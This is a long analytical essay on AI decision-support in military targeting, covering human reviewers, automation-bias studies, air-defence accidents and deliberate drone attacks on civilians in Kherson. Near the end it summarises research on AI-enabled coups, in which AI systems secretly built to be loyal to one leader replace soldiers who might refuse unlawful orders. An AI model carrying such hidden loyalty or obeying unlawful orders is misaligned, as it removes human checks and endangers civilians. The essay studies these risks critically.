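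Even a very low error rate can allow a disaster. If the school in Minab had been the only wrong entry among 1,000 targets, 99.9% of the list would have been right. Nobody outside the US government knows how many other entries were wrong.

The daily figures may make the faster system look worse than it is, because a faster campaign may also be shorter. If there are only 300 targets in the war, staff working by hand will need 30 days and make about 15 wrong strikes, while staff using the software will need 3 days and make about 6. Speed by itself therefore doesn't increase the total harm, but the harm grows if commanders keep adding targets once they can attack them quickly.

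The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the American target list in the weeks before the war with Iran. A bigger list could help civilians if commanders used it to choose the targets with the fewest people nearby. Whether they do that or attack every target on the list depends on their orders.

### Lawful targets and restraint

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that software can increase destruction even when every target is lawful.

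International humanitarian law limits which attacks armies may carry out, but it does not require them to attack. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law allowed, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they could not find more. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Once targets are no longer scarce, only the law and commanders' restraint limit the destruction, and commanders may show little restraint in a bitter war.

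The rule of proportionality does not solve this, because attackers apply it to each attack separately. Suppose a commander expects each of 500 strikes to kill one civilian, and the military advantage of each strike justifies that death. All 500 may be lawful, but together they kill 500 civilians and may leave a district uninhabitable. Perhaps nobody would have approved that outcome as a single plan. The total harm can therefore be something no one intended, even when someone approved every strike and each one hit its intended target.

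In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Dan Summers (2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or lose the cooperation of local people who were providing intelligence. No fixed rule settles these policy questions, so they are hard to automate and easy to skip when there are 50 new targets every day.

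Shany and Shereshevsky consider making the law stricter for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be difficult to define, and that a fixed limit could encourage the defending side to place its forces among civilians. It would also be hard to say which strikes either rule covers, since nearly every modern strike involves some software.

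One reply is that commanders decide how many targets to strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack on Iran shortened the time for preparing targets. Armies also destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without target-generating software, so a lack of precise targets does not reliably restrain a government that wants to bomb. Shortages of aircraft, crews and missiles can also limit a campaign, even when there are enough targets.

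Shereshevsky concedes much of this. He calls the argument theoretical, and says it is an open question whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy less without these systems. The argument is most persuasive for an army that has plenty of bombs but few known targets. Kochavi's figures suggest that Israel was in this position before 2021. The argument is weaker for the United States in Iran, because the United States already had decades of target records.

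But the reply assumes that commanders would want the same number of strikes whatever tools they had. What people order depends partly on what they think is possible. A president who hears that his staff need three weeks to prepare 1,000 targets may wait or settle for 200. If software cuts that to three days, he may ask for all 1,000. The software would then have changed his choice, though he would still be responsible for it.

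### Using software to remove targets

The same technology could also take targets off a list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly built tools for Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Summers wants allied governments to insist on such uses, so that the technology that speeds up targeting also improves oversight.

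Using software to flag possible errors in a target list is promising because false alarms do much less damage here than they do in an autonomous weapon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the tool flags 90% of these along with 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 18 wrong records and 49 correct ones. The 49 false alarms only take up analysts' time, because those targets are valid. At four hours each, checking all 67 would take 268 hours, compared with 4,000 for the whole list, but the tool would miss two wrong records.

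These checks would work best on places that leave public traces, as the school did. They would be less useful where a family is living in a disused barracks or where the government has shut down the internet. An opponent could also label a command post as a school on a public map. Analysts would then have to examine the site closely before any attack, which they should be doing anyway.

How commanders respond to a warning matters more than the quality of the software. If CNN's sources are right, commanders planning the Iran campaign already had warnings about old intelligence and bypassed them to save time. They could have bypassed a better tool's warnings too. The Pentagon could instead set the system to hold back any flagged target until a named person has looked at recent evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead. This would slow the opening of a war, and a commander in a hurry would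 have to accept fewer targets on the first day.

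## What the person who approves a strike contributes

Requiring a named person to review each flagged target brings the outcome closer to what the commander meant only if that person can tell good targets from bad ones and rejects the bad ones. Armed forces often answer objections to decision-support software by pointing out that a human approves every strike, but approval alone doesn't show that the reviewer is rejecting the right proposals.

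### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer may accept wrong advice because of automation bias or reject correct advice because of algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm deserves trust.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People may act on wrong guidance from a system, or they may fail to act because the system gave no alert. Some staff reportedly made the second error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to catch outdated records.

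Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. The table shows what five imaginary reviewers would let through.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Catches 20% of wrong targets and rejects no right ones | 40 | 950 | 4.0% |
| Catches 80% of wrong targets and rejects no right ones | 10 | 950 | 1.0% |
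| Catches 80% of wrong targets but also rejects 40% of right ones | 10 | 570 | 1.7% |
| Rejects half of all targets at random | 25 | 475 | 5.0% |

The reviewer who rejects targets at random halves the number of wrong strikes, but a commander could achieve the same by drawing lots. Each remaining strike is just as likely to be wrong as before. If a reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong targets and a share *a* of the right ones, the odds that an approved target is wrong change by a factor of

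**(1 − c) / (1 − a)**

The reviewer improves the list only if *c* is larger than *a*, so a sceptical reviewer may not improve it. An experiment that measures only how often people reject a machine's advice therefore cannot show whether they improve on that advice.

In the four-part formula, a reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong targets and rejects no right ones raises *r*, the chance that the target record is right, from 0.95 to 0.99. If the other factors stay the same, the match with intent rises only from about 77% to 80%, but the reviewer has removed from the list 40 places that nobody meant to attack.

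### Experiments with civilians

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments, one with 135 people and a second, online, with 423. In each of 12 rounds, participants acting as drone operators saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

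The robot gave random opinions, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, which was online. Their initial answers had been right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the first experiment and 41.3% in the second, below the 50% expected from guessing.

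Participants often changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

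But participants had little else to go on. They could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which would have been a reasonable guess if the robot had worked. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting. The experiments are better evidence of what people do when they can't independently check the advice they are given. A reviewer who sees only a map symbol and a recommendation is in much the same position.

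Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

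The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People also switched more often when the aircraft was harder to see, and less often if they had done well in practice rounds.

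These rates look much lower than Holbrook's, partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals only for rounds in which the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn also include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, which left no reason to switch. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so switching in 16–25% of all rounds would mean switching in roughly 32–50% of disagreements. Half of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

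### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group.

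The cadets also rightly gave more weight to advice from a well-tested adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference.

The study put algorithm aversion at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are weak evidence that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because the study counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included those in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so many of the participants counted as averse may have had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from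 confidence in a first answer.

The study cautiously attributes the cadets' better results to military education. Cadets also scored higher in practice rounds, 77% against 52% for the public, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference in results. Selection could still explain some of it, since West Point chooses its students and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public also took the survey three years earlier than the cadets, before AI chatbots became common.

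*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to the work of a real reviewer. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

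This contradicts a common assumption among legal scholars. For example, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a law article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warns that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. Shereshevsky argues that writers have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence from targeting. He adds that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

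The comparison shows only how much soldiers trust a machine relative to a person. They could approve fewer of the software's proposals than of an officer's and still approve too many of both. Greater caution about software also does not mean that they reject the mistaken proposals. The extra information would improve decisions only if it helped soldiers recognise bad proposals. If it merely reassured them, they would approve more strikes without catching more mistakes. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, calls the research interesting, but a reader of his blog asked whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are studying them.

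*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied faster decisions, made by trainee officers in Australia. The trainees acted as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They could shoot or hold fire as they watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels of the kind that AI vision software generates, half of them wrong, and the other clips had no labels. The researchers tested 54 trainees with clear video, then darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27.

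The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. The object the stranger held mattered far more. When the stranger wore military clothing and had a wrong label in clear video, the researchers' model estimates that trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle, but only 32% if it was an oddly shaped camera. About two in three would therefore have shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not reliably prevent this, even though such software is meant to identify objects.

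Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. That was sensible, since the software was wrong half the time, but they might have treated a more accurate system differently. The samples were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the video was blurred, trainees reported in nearly half of their responses to wrong labels that the label had negatively affected their decision.

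### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they could check for themselves | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people, most of them online | Only their memory of a brief image | Most reversed their answer when a random adviser disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | A partly hidden aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | Switching was highest among people with a little knowledge of AI |
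| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The same aircraft task | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information in a replica targeting system | Participants trusted software less than human officers |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Video of the person and the object | Labels had no significant effect |

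The best explanation for the differences is how much participants could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and usually gave in, while the Australian trainees had the stranger in front of them and mostly ignored the labels. Results within the studies support this. Holbrook's participants who stuck to their answers were initially more confident than those who changed them, and Horowitz and Kahn found more switching when the aircraft was harder to see.

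Military experience may also matter, but nobody has given Holbrook's task to soldiers. Without the chance to look again, the trainees might have deferred as readily as anyone else to a robot that gave random advice.

High stakes seem to make people more careful. The Israeli participants were most wary of the software when many civilians could die, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Time pressure only partly explains why people defer. Participants deferred most often in Holbrook's experiments, where they could think as long as they liked. But some Australian trainees complained that their clips were too slow, and the researchers suspect that more urgency would have made them rely more on the labels.

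None of these experiments reproduced wartime conditions such as lethal consequences or 20 hours without sleep. The advice was also far worse than an army would accept from software in regular use. The quality of the advice matters because people may become less watchful as a system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If only one proposal in 200 is wrong, a reviewer may approve correct proposals for days before a wrong one appears.

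Armies could measure both *c* and *a* directly by slipping known errors into realistic target lists during long exercises, at about the rate they expect from the software, and counting how many wrong and right targets each reviewer rejects. None of the five studies provides both values for a real targeting staff.

Reviewers also judge how much harm is acceptable, and advice can influence that judgment. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months training alongside either a robot or a human adviser. In an imaginary war, the cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed more civilians, 48.8% of cadets with a robot adviser and 47.6% of those with a human adviser changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended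 protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of these changes may have come from thinking again. The results still complicate the idea of using human approval to keep a strike close to human intent, because if advice can change how many civilian deaths a reviewer will accept, the reviewer's intent comes partly from the advice. Human advisers had about as much influence as robots, so human advice raises the same problem.

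### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

People reviewing an air-defence system's output have made fatal mistakes in combat. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks and classifies aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, recounts the official finding that Aegis supplied accurate data. The system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

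Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected correct information from the system. An article from the Stanley Center instead says that Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. The official finding is hard to reconcile with that account. But "aversion" may also be the wrong word, because the crew may not have known they were contradicting the system.

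The Aegis display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work it out by comparing altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems during the Vietnam War and had argued fiercely for an indicator that would show this.

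Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number received accurate information about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending, and their mistake came from trusting the system.

The Patriot failed in the other direction during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without hurting anyone. About a week after that, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Ding counts these three incidents among only 12 Patriot engagements in the conflict.

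CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the US Army managed the Patriot and the Navy managed Aegis, a very similar system. The Navy trained several sailors to help identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft.

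John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Breaking Defense, which quotes him, reports that the Navy pilot died after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Requiring approval did not give operators a better way to recognise an American aircraft.

Real targets for the Patriot were also rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a threat, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. An operator who approved every alarm would have been right about twice as often as wrong, but would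 still have fired at about four friendly aircraft.

Telling crews to trust their systems less might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would have been bad advice for a crew with seconds to stop a real missile. Aboard the *Vincennes*, more attention to the system's altitude data could have saved the airliner. A general instruction to trust or distrust the system therefore cannot prevent both kinds of failure. Crews need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and they need a display that lets them check.

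### How long a reviewer has

The *Vincennes* crew had to decide while the aircraft was approaching, whereas staff who review fixed targets can often start days or weeks ahead. If a single team had reviewed all 1,000 targets from the first day of the war with Iran that same day, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten teams splitting the work would have had about 14 minutes for each.

The real reviews took place at least partly before the war, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. If five teams had worked around the clock for three days beforehand, each target would have received almost 22 minutes. Teams cannot review targets in advance if they appear during a battle, such as a rocket launcher about to drive away. Reports of individual reviews are also disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts that Lavender's targets were reviewed in seconds were probably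 wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every five minutes of checking halves the chance that a reviewer overlooks an error. The reviewer would catch about 18% of the wrong targets in 86 seconds and about 81% in 12 minutes. So the reviewer who leaves 40 wrong targets on a list of 1,000 and the one who leaves 10 could be the same person with different amounts of time. But at 12 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 200 hours, more than eight teams could finish in a day.

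More time would not have exposed the error at Minab, however, if reviewers had spent it rereading the same outdated record.

### Options that never reach the screen

Even a patient and well-trained reviewer cannot judge what the software leaves out. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* that this problem is separate from automation bias. With automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows only one target, having already filtered out the others, along with other explanations of what the remaining target might be. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but does not know the alternatives.

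For example, software might estimate a 60% chance that a building is a command post, a 30% chance that it is a clinic and a 10% chance that it is empty. If the screen shows only the most likely answer, "command post", a commander who would never knowingly accept a 30% chance of hitting a clinic might approve the strike.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system was supposed to track a man through hotel surveillance cameras. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave the camera there a low priority and promoted footage with more confident matches. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left, by rewinding the video and recognising his uneven walk.

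This is one anecdote, and Talbert does not present it as proof. The experiments on reviewers don't test the argument either, because they measure how people respond to advice about something already in front of them. One could also object that commanders have always depended on other people to filter information, since a general does not see the fifty buildings that junior analysts have dismissed. Talbert accepts that the pressures are old and blames the software less than institutions that reward speed. But a general can ask the analysts which buildings they dismissed and why. With software, that is possible only if its designers made it record the rejected options and gave someone a way to see them.

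Talbert mainly proposes that military doctrine specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He would also separate the people who find a target from those who authorise the attack, and hide the software's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. The person authorising the strike would have to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Challenging a target should be as easy as accepting it, since people will tend to approve if approving takes one click and questioning takes five.

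These measures take time and staff, and Talbert would relax some of them for missile defence, where seconds matter. He also expects people under pressure to find ways around them. A required sentence could easily become a stock phrase that reviewers paste into every record. The rule about competing explanations looks the most useful, because it gives the reviewer new information, while the others mostly make the reviewer think more about the same information.

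### A mistake without AI

People make terrible mistakes without any software, so it would be unfair to compare AI-assisted reviewers with perfect judgment. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one such mistake from August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages suggested that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

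Every source agreed, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

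The two positions are compatible, since a tool that raises doubts can help a reviewer without replacing one. But the tool would have to find a contradiction that the soldiers had missed, and Ramos does not say that the available data contained one. A single incident also cannot show how often people make such mistakes. To find out whether AI reduces them, researchers would need to give the same cases to reviewers with and without AI, then count the wrong targets they approve and the right ones they reject.

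Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. An officer who approves a strike on the only building shown on a screen after 86 seconds could say the same, but would have had much less influence over what the weapon hit.

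## When the intent itself is to do wrong

Ramos meant to hit enemy fighters but wounded two of his own men, so a result closer to his intent would have been better. But if the person giving an order means to kill civilians, a weapon that carries it out faithfully makes things worse.

Under the four-part formula, a strike that kills a civilian counts as a success if the pilot meant to kill him. When a drone pilot decides to kill a civilian on a bicycle, the target is who the pilot thinks he is, and any harm to bystanders is within what the pilot will accept. The victim's survival then depends mainly on *h*, the chance that the weapon hits. If terminal guidance raised the success rate from 43% to 74%, as the rough calculation for Jajcay's team suggested it might, 31 more of every 100 attacks on civilians would succeed.

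### Drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson

In July 2024, Russian drone units began systematically attacking civilians in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro River from their positions. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people from the area and 124 videos of attacks whose locations investigators established. It documents attacks in Kherson and 16 other places, along more than 100 kilometres of the river. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

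The pilots followed people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Some waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. In October 2024 a drone hit an ambulance that had come for a woman wounded by shelling in the village of Veletenske. When a second ambulance arrived, another drone set it on fire, and the driver burned inside it.

The pilots in these attacks watched their targets through live cameras, mostly in daylight, and the investigators found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes they examined, so poor information does not explain the attacks. Telegram channels linked to Russian units posted hundreds of the videos, often with threats or mocking captions. The Commission concluded that the pilots had attacked civilians intentionally, which is a war crime, and that the campaign amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.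 Human Rights Watch (2025) also concluded that the video feeds left "little doubt" about the pilots' intent.

In the October 2025 press release *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, the Commission said that the attacks had spread and the affected area now extended over 300 kilometres. The full United Nations report cites local authorities' figures of more than 200 civilians killed, more than 2,000 injured and nearly 3,000 homes damaged in three provinces since July 2024.

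The Commission also looked into Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas. It said it could not finish the inquiry because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and received no answers from Russia.

More recent figures are broken down by weapon or place, not by intent. In October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians in Ukraine and injured 380, according to UN monitoring data in the Bulgarian news report *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). That was 19% of the month's civilian casualties. Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). In Kherson province, all weapons together killed 6 people and injured 105, fewer than in previous months. The monitors think a temporary local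 ceasefire may partly explain the decrease.

These drones had human pilots, so the attacks are evidence against the idea that a person in the loop is enough to protect civilians. Each pilot could see the target and call off the attack until the last moment, which is closer control than most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would require. The pilots used that control to kill civilians.

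An autonomous drone could carry out much the same campaign. One of the Telegram channels declared that "any transport" in a red zone was a legitimate target, and some posts included a map with about 45 square kilometres marked in red. A drone that attacked every vehicle it recognised in that area would be doing what its users wanted, and they would not need a pilot willing to watch the attacks.

### Soldiers who refused

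Many armies require soldiers to refuse orders that are plainly criminal. The best-known example of someone stepping in comes from the Vietnam War, at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers on 16 March 1968. The US Army later put the number at 347, while the Vietnamese memorial there lists 504. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He arranged for other helicopters to fly about a dozen people out, and his protests helped to end the killing.

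By then most of the victims were dead. A few soldiers on the ground had refused to shoot, but many others had obeyed, and officers helped conceal the massacre for more than a year.

The historian Christopher Browning describes a worse failure in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 a German police battalion received orders to shoot Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. More dropped out during the day, but the rest still killed about 1,500 people.

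Refusing an order is more effective when a leader has nobody else to send. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army sent other commanders, and its soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

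Famous cases may understate how often refusal works, because a successful refusal can go unrecorded. If a Russian pilot over Kherson turned his drone away from a bus, nobody would have posted the video. Leaders may also hold back orders they expect soldiers to reject. The historical record is enough to conclude that refusal is unreliable, but we can't tell from it how many massacres the possibility of refusal has prevented.

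### Fewer people to persuade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove this check. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, while machines would not. He mainly fears that autonomous weapons could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today (2026) reports his warning that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones.

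*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. A would-be dictator normally has to win over soldiers and officials. AI systems could replace many of them and be loyal to one leader, either openly or because someone secretly built in that loyalty during development. Davidson discusses the paper in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

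The damage could begin well before a coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces staff in armed forces and intelligence agencies, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly.

The fewer soldiers a leader needs, the easier it is to find enough who are willing to do wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an army of 100,000 would willingly fire on crowds in their own capital. A leader who needs 50,000 soldiers to hold the city has only 10,000 willing ones and must get 40,000 others to take part. If software lets 500 people do the same job, the leader has twenty times as many willing soldiers as the plan requires and can choose the most loyal.

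Real systems are a long way from this, although software like Swarmer's already lets smaller crews fly groups of bomber drones. People still have to build, charge, launch and repair drones, and any of them could refuse. But unlike an infantryman ordered to fire on a crowd, a mechanic who charges batteries may never learn what the drones are used for.

Obedient soldiers have also carried out most of history's coups, so having fewer soldiers doesn't always increase the danger. Weapons that accepted orders only from a lawful chain of command could stop a coup by colonels whom human troops might have followed. Amodei also thinks democracies have legitimate uses for autonomous weapons, including the defence of Ukraine, and his company supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies.

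### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, given how badly people behave in wartime. Robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. They don't need to protect themselves, so they could hold fire until a person has shown hostile intent. They could also record what nearby soldiers do and report crimes.

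Arkin supported this with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, and only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

My Lai supports both Arkin and his critics. The company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, and some soldiers wanted revenge, a motive a machine would not have had. But a helicopter pilot also landed between the soldiers and the villagers, which a machine would not have done unless someone had programmed it to.

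Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against a set of prohibitions and blocks any that breaks one. In simulations published in 2009, the software stopped an aircraft from attacking enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. Arkin's broader design let an operator override a block after accepting responsibility for the override.

A more recent supporter is David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, explains why he changed his mind. He thinks developers should now be able to train AI to balance military effect against civilian harm, using weights that commanders set in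 advance. The system would log those weights so that investigators could examine them later, which they can rarely do with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire.

Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors than people, but he cites no tests. Arkin's simulations show that software can apply a prohibition when someone supplies the facts, such as that a place is a cemetery. But software on a drone over a real city has to identify the cemetery from camera images.

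Even crude software might do better than a malicious person. The pilots over Kherson could see that they were aiming at ambulances and attacked them anyway. A filter that recognised nine out of ten ambulances and blocked attacks on them would spare most of them. But a unit that hunts ambulances would not install such a filter, or would switch it off.

### Who controls the refusal rules

Under Omand's proposal, commanders set the weights. Suppose a weapon gives each target a military value in points, subtracts *w* points for every civilian death it expects, and attacks if the result is above zero. Take a target worth 30 points where it expects five civilian deaths:

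| Points subtracted per civilian death (*w*) | Score | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | Holds fire |
| 2 | 20 | Attacks |
| 0 | 30 | Attacks, however many civilians are nearby |

A commander who changes *w* from 10 to 0 changes every weapon in the force at once, and no soldier has to agree. A negative *w* would make the weapons rank targets higher for having more civilians nearby. Human soldiers are harder to change all at once, although propaganda and brutal training have often changed them over time.

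Omand would reply that the commander would be easier to hold accountable because the log records who changed the weight. That helps if a prosecutor can get the log, but the government that ordered the killing will usually hold it and may delete it. Records also don't necessarily deter anyone. The Commission built much of its case on video from the attacking drones, which the Telegram channels had proudly published while the attacks continued.

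Manufacturers could build in rules that users cannot change, but the Kherson campaign suggests they may have little control after a sale. Most of the drones visible in the Telegram posts came from the Chinese company DJI. The Commission notes that DJI says its products are not for military use, and that the company suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and barred its dealers from selling there. Software companies may know even less about how governments use their products. Forethought points out that government contracts often require these companies to keep no data.

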